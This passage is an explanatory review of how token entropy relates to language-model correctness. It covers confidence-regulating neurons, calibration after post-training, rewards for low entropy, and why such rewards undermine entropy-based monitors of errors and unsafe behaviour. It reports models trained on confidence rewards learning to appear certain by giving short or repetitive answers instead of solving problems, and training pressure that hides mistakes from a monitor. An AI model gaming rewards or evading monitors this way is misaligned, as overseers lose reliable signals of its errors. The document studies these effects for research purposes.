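None of these three entropy methods has results for a frontier model. The reward and the faithfulness detector were tested on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the reminder on models with at most 32 billion. Zhang and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4 but measured its refusals, not its entropy. Outside researchers would struggle to fill this gap because commercial interfaces return only limited probabilities, but the developers could do it.

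The studies also score only text, not the actions of agents that run commands or send messages. A command has rigid syntax, so most of its tokens may have low entropy whether it deletes a temporary file or a company's records. Zhang and colleagues suggest running their activation check just before an agent acts, but leave this to future work.

Harmful behaviour that a model carries out confidently is the hardest case for the entropy reward. If a model chooses a harmful action 99% of the time, the entropy at that choice is close to zero, and rewarding low entropy would reinforce the action. SafeRemind could still trigger there, but it would work only if the model followed the reminder. Researchers could test this directly by training a model to carry out a harmful behaviour reliably, then measuring whether entropy still separates that behaviour from the model's refusals.

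## How entropy changes without a change in knowledge

Raising the temperature makes a model's predictions less certain without changing which token is most likely. Mechanisms inside the model and some kinds of training have much the same effect. A detector that relies on entropy can therefore stop working even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in the last layer of a language model act like a built-in temperature setting. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work in GPT-2 and reports finding them in models from several other families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

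The last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state. The model divides this list by its spread, a step called layer normalisation, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to get a score for every token. Certain directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on the result of this multiplication. Entropy neurons add to the hidden state almost entirely in those directions, so they barely affect any token's score directly. But they make the hidden state larger, so the model divides by a larger number and all the scores shrink by the same factor. Doubling the divisor would have the same effect as doubling the temperature.

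To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activity, once letting the divisor change and once holding it constant. For randomly chosen neurons, this affected the model's predictions about equally in both cases. For six entropy neurons in the smallest GPT-2, it affected them much less when the divisor was held constant.

One of these neurons seems to lower the model's confidence when it copies text. When a passage appears twice, the model can predict the second copy with near certainty. Researchers repeated 100-token passages and stopped the neuron from becoming more active in the second copy than it had been on average in the first. This reduced entropy in the second copy by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly less confident but reduces the penalty when the model is confidently wrong. The entropy of repeated text therefore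 depends partly on how much the model's confidence is lowered, as well as on how predictable the text is.

If a model always writes the most likely token, a neuron that only rescales the scores cannot change its answers. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Copying Modulation* that entropy neurons do change a few answers. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and checked whether the model repeated the false claim, gave the fact it had learned or wrote something else. They fixed 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, at their average activity. Of the answers that had matched neither the claim nor the fact, 2.5% switched to the false claim, compared with 0.3% when random sets of neurons were fixed instead. Of the answers that had given the learned fact, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for the random sets.

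Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. The effect is real but small in Phi-1.5, where at least 96% of answers of each type stayed the same. The evidence is weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where 7% to 9% of random neuron sets changed at least as many answers as the entropy neurons did.

A model can also have low entropy in its output but high entropy in its earlier layers. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) applies the output matrix to earlier layers and finds that entropy stays high until the last few, where it drops sharply. The paper suggests that the middle layers still hold alternatives that reinforcement learning has suppressed in the final distribution. Some of that entropy may be an artefact, because the output matrix was trained only on the last layer.

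### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives an 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

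Poor calibration doesn't necessarily make a detector worse. Suppose a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time when it gives its choice a probability of 60%, and 80% of the time when it gives its choice 80%. If training doubles the differences between scores, those probabilities become 69% and 94%. The model is now overconfident, but its more confident answers are still more likely to be right, so the AUROC is unchanged. A detector gets worse only if training sharpens some wrong answers more than right ones, as instruction tuning seems to do in the tests by Yeom and colleagues.

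RLVR also makes models more confident in wrong answers. Jin, Gao and colleagues compared average log-probabilities per token before and after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Both right and wrong answers became more probable, and the gap between them narrowed. Penalizing entropy worsened this effect, while rewarding entropy reduced it. However, the gap has to narrow as both averages approach zero, the highest possible log-probability. If the average rises from −0.30 to −0.03 nats for wrong answers and from −0.20 to −0.02 for right ones, the gap shrinks tenfold, although the ranking may be the same.

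*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at the tokens its method treats as critical. Entropy started at about 1.6 in both right and wrong attempts, but it fell faster in the wrong ones and ended lower. Yu and colleagues found the opposite in all 12 of their trained models. They averaged over every token, so both results can be correct.

The effect also depends on the type of post-training. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared models after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades the text that a weaker one writes. Reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence for choosing among finished answers, but only after the model had settled on an approach. After distillation, confidence was useful early in the reasoning, but later, higher confidence could go with lower accuracy. A cutoff chosen for one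 version of a model may therefore fail on another.

### Rewarding low entropy without correct answers

If confident answers are more often right, rewarding confidence might improve a model without anyone supplying correct answers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewarding each attempt with the negative of its total token entropy. The last column of the table gives results for rewarding correct answers instead, using RLOO, a method similar to GRPO.

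| Model and benchmarks | Before training | Low-entropy reward | Correct-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Qwen model, five in mathematics | 24.9% | 42.9% | 43.9% |
| 7B Qwen model, two in coding | 22.3% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five in mathematics | 19.6% | 19.9% | 25.6% |

Training for low entropy improved the Qwen model almost as much as training for correct answers, but it barely improved Llama. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the method works only if a model is already capable enough for its confidence to track correctness. On a test of predicting individual people's values, the method raised accuracy only from 65.9% to 66.0%. The researchers used results on a validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run, so their tables wouldn't show a decline in performance after that point.

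They also reduced entropy without any training, by adjusting the model's token scores at each step. This raised average accuracy on the five maths benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.2 points for three models. Lowering the temperature until entropy fell far enough did better for two of the three, with gains of 2.8 and 3.5 points. Temperature doesn't change how the model ranks the possible tokens at each step, so sharpening the distribution alone can improve accuracy a little.

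*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained six models with a reward for low average entropy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME. For most benchmarks, training used the test questions but not their answers.

Some of the improvement came from better formatting, because automatic graders often reject a right answer in the wrong format. Over five benchmarks, the same model averaged 50.2% before training, 52.8% with a reward only for correct format, and 57.7% with the entropy reward. Random rewards also gave 52.8%, so about a third of the gain required no information about confidence. The entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, which is good evidence that it does more than improve formatting.

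Training a model to lower its entropy may mostly bring out abilities it already has. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten training steps, which is too little for a model to learn much mathematics. Training can also target semantic entropy, which falls as the model's answers to a question agree more in meaning. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on maths benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

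### When confidence rises and accuracy falls

These gains don't last in longer training runs. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with five rewards based on confidence or on agreement between attempts. At first, rewarding agreement worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Performance eventually got worse under nearly all the settings they tried, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

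They explain this mathematically for majority voting, which rewards the attempts that give the model's most common answer. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of that answer by a constant. A factor of 2 would raise the answer's probability from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Real training raises the odds by less in each round.

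He, Zuo and colleagues got results that fit this account when they trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding high-probability text. In 22 cases the model only became surer of its original answer, and in three its answer changed between right and wrong. But training on problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong attempts still corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems. Sharpening can help on unseen problems where the model already leans towards the right answer.

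In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with four confidence rewards, one of them for low token entropy. Accuracy with the low-entropy reward peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps and then stagnated or fell, while GRPO with correct-answer rewards reached 15.4% at step 100. The worst of the four rewards had cut accuracy to 9.3% by step 200. The next table shows how the models' answers changed.

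| | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | GRPO, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Average surprisal per token (nats) | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The models had learned to appear certain without solving the problem, by giving short answers that avoid difficult steps or by repeating text, which is easy to predict. The damage was harder to undo after longer training. A model switched to correct-answer rewards after 50 steps reached 15.1%, nearly the same as one trained with them from the start, but a model switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0%.

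The model's wrong answers seem to drive the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training on the model's own majority answers improved performance at first, then quickly hurt it as fewer of those answers were right. Performance stayed stable when the researchers left out the wrong answers. This filtering requires knowing the correct answers, so it can't be used when they are unavailable.

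The number of training problems also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that above a threshold number of problems, the model converges on the same answer to all of them. Its own reward reaches the maximum while accuracy falls to chance. Below the threshold, the same algorithm only sharpens the model's answers to each problem separately. He, Zuo and colleagues avoided this collapse with small datasets and recommend confidence rewards mainly for adapting a model to a narrow set of problems.

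### Why a training target makes a poor monitor

Entropy can warn of errors only if wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones. A reward for low entropy weakens this tendency because it favours any change that lowers entropy, including greater certainty about a mistake. Suppose two wrong attempts average 0.2 and 0.6 nats and a right one averages 0.4. The reward favours the wrong attempt at 0.2 nats over the right one, so the model learns to make more mistakes that an entropy monitor would miss. Shen and colleagues' safety reward would have the same problem if anyone also used low entropy to check that a model was behaving safely.

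GRPO can keep up this pressure even when almost no entropy is left. It scales advantages to the spread of rewards within each group, so the difference between 0.010 and 0.011 nats can produce as large an advantage as the difference between 0.1 and 1.0 nats.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues compared right and wrong programs from two models after about 100 training steps. One model was trained with a confidence reward and the other on correct answers. The confidence reward made the model surer of both right and wrong programs, and its confidence levels for the two overlapped more, so they were harder to tell apart by confidence.

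Monitoring a different confidence measure from the one used in training wouldn't have helped much. Jin, Zhao and colleagues checked token entropy, average log-probability, the margin and a measure called self-certainty, and all four separated correct from incorrect programs less well after training on self-certainty alone. All four are computed from the same next-token distributions, so training that sharpens those distributions affects them all. A useful check would need other information, such as the result of running the program.

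Researchers have also deliberately altered a model's stated probabilities while its answers stayed the same.

### What certainty reflects besides correctness

Even without confidence rewards, a model's certainty depends on much more than whether it is right. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss families on AIME and GPQA-Diamond questions. It measured how well certainty separates right from wrong answers to the same question, and how well it identifies the questions a model usually gets right. The table gives both scores, averaged over all models and question sets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

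| Measure, averaged over the whole response | Right or wrong answer to the same question | Easier or harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap between the 1st and 20th most likely tokens | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log-probability of the most likely token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

Entropy partly reflects how hard a question is for the model, but it hardly separates the model's right answers to the same question from its wrong ones. Within questions, entropy scores 0.666 for the smaller Gemma model and between 0.48 and 0.51 for the other four. Scores are higher across questions than within them, partly because of questions that a model always or never gets right. Without those questions, the score gap's average across questions falls from 0.740 to 0.666, and the difference from its average within questions is no longer statistically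 clear. For entropy, the difference remains.

Many published AUROCs combine answers to different questions, which hides this weakness. When Zhou, Zhu and colleagues pooled all the answers, the score gap had an AUROC of 0.799, but for pairs of answers to the same question it was 0.583. About 99% of the pooled pairs came from different questions, so the pooled figure mostly reflects how question difficulty varies. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so a reward for low entropy relies on the comparison where entropy is least informative. This may help explain why the reward's gains run out.

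Certainty also depends on the kind of text. All five models were more certain on average about digits, mathematical symbols, punctuation and formatting than about ordinary words. Certainty was also higher for the later pieces of a word than for the first, since the first piece usually determines the rest. A response with more formulas or longer words can therefore have lower average entropy without being more likely to be right. Removing the later pieces of words from the average didn't reliably improve predictions.

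The first 1,000 tokens of a response indicate the question's difficulty nearly as well as the whole response does, but they are a poor guide to whether that response will be right. The end of the response is a better guide, although even the tokens of the final answer reached an AUROC of only 0.633. Prabhudesai and colleagues had also found that confidence near the end of a response correlated best with accuracy.

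Zhou, Zhu and colleagues used this difference in timing to reduce computation. Their method usually samples fewer responses when the openings are confident, then gives responses with confident endings more weight in the vote. It averaged 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for an ordinary majority vote over 256 responses, and generated 82% fewer tokens. The early signal accounted for the entire reduction in tokens, and the late signal added about one percentage point of accuracy.

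Newer models also do more reasoning that never appears as text, and the entropy of the written tokens can't cover it.
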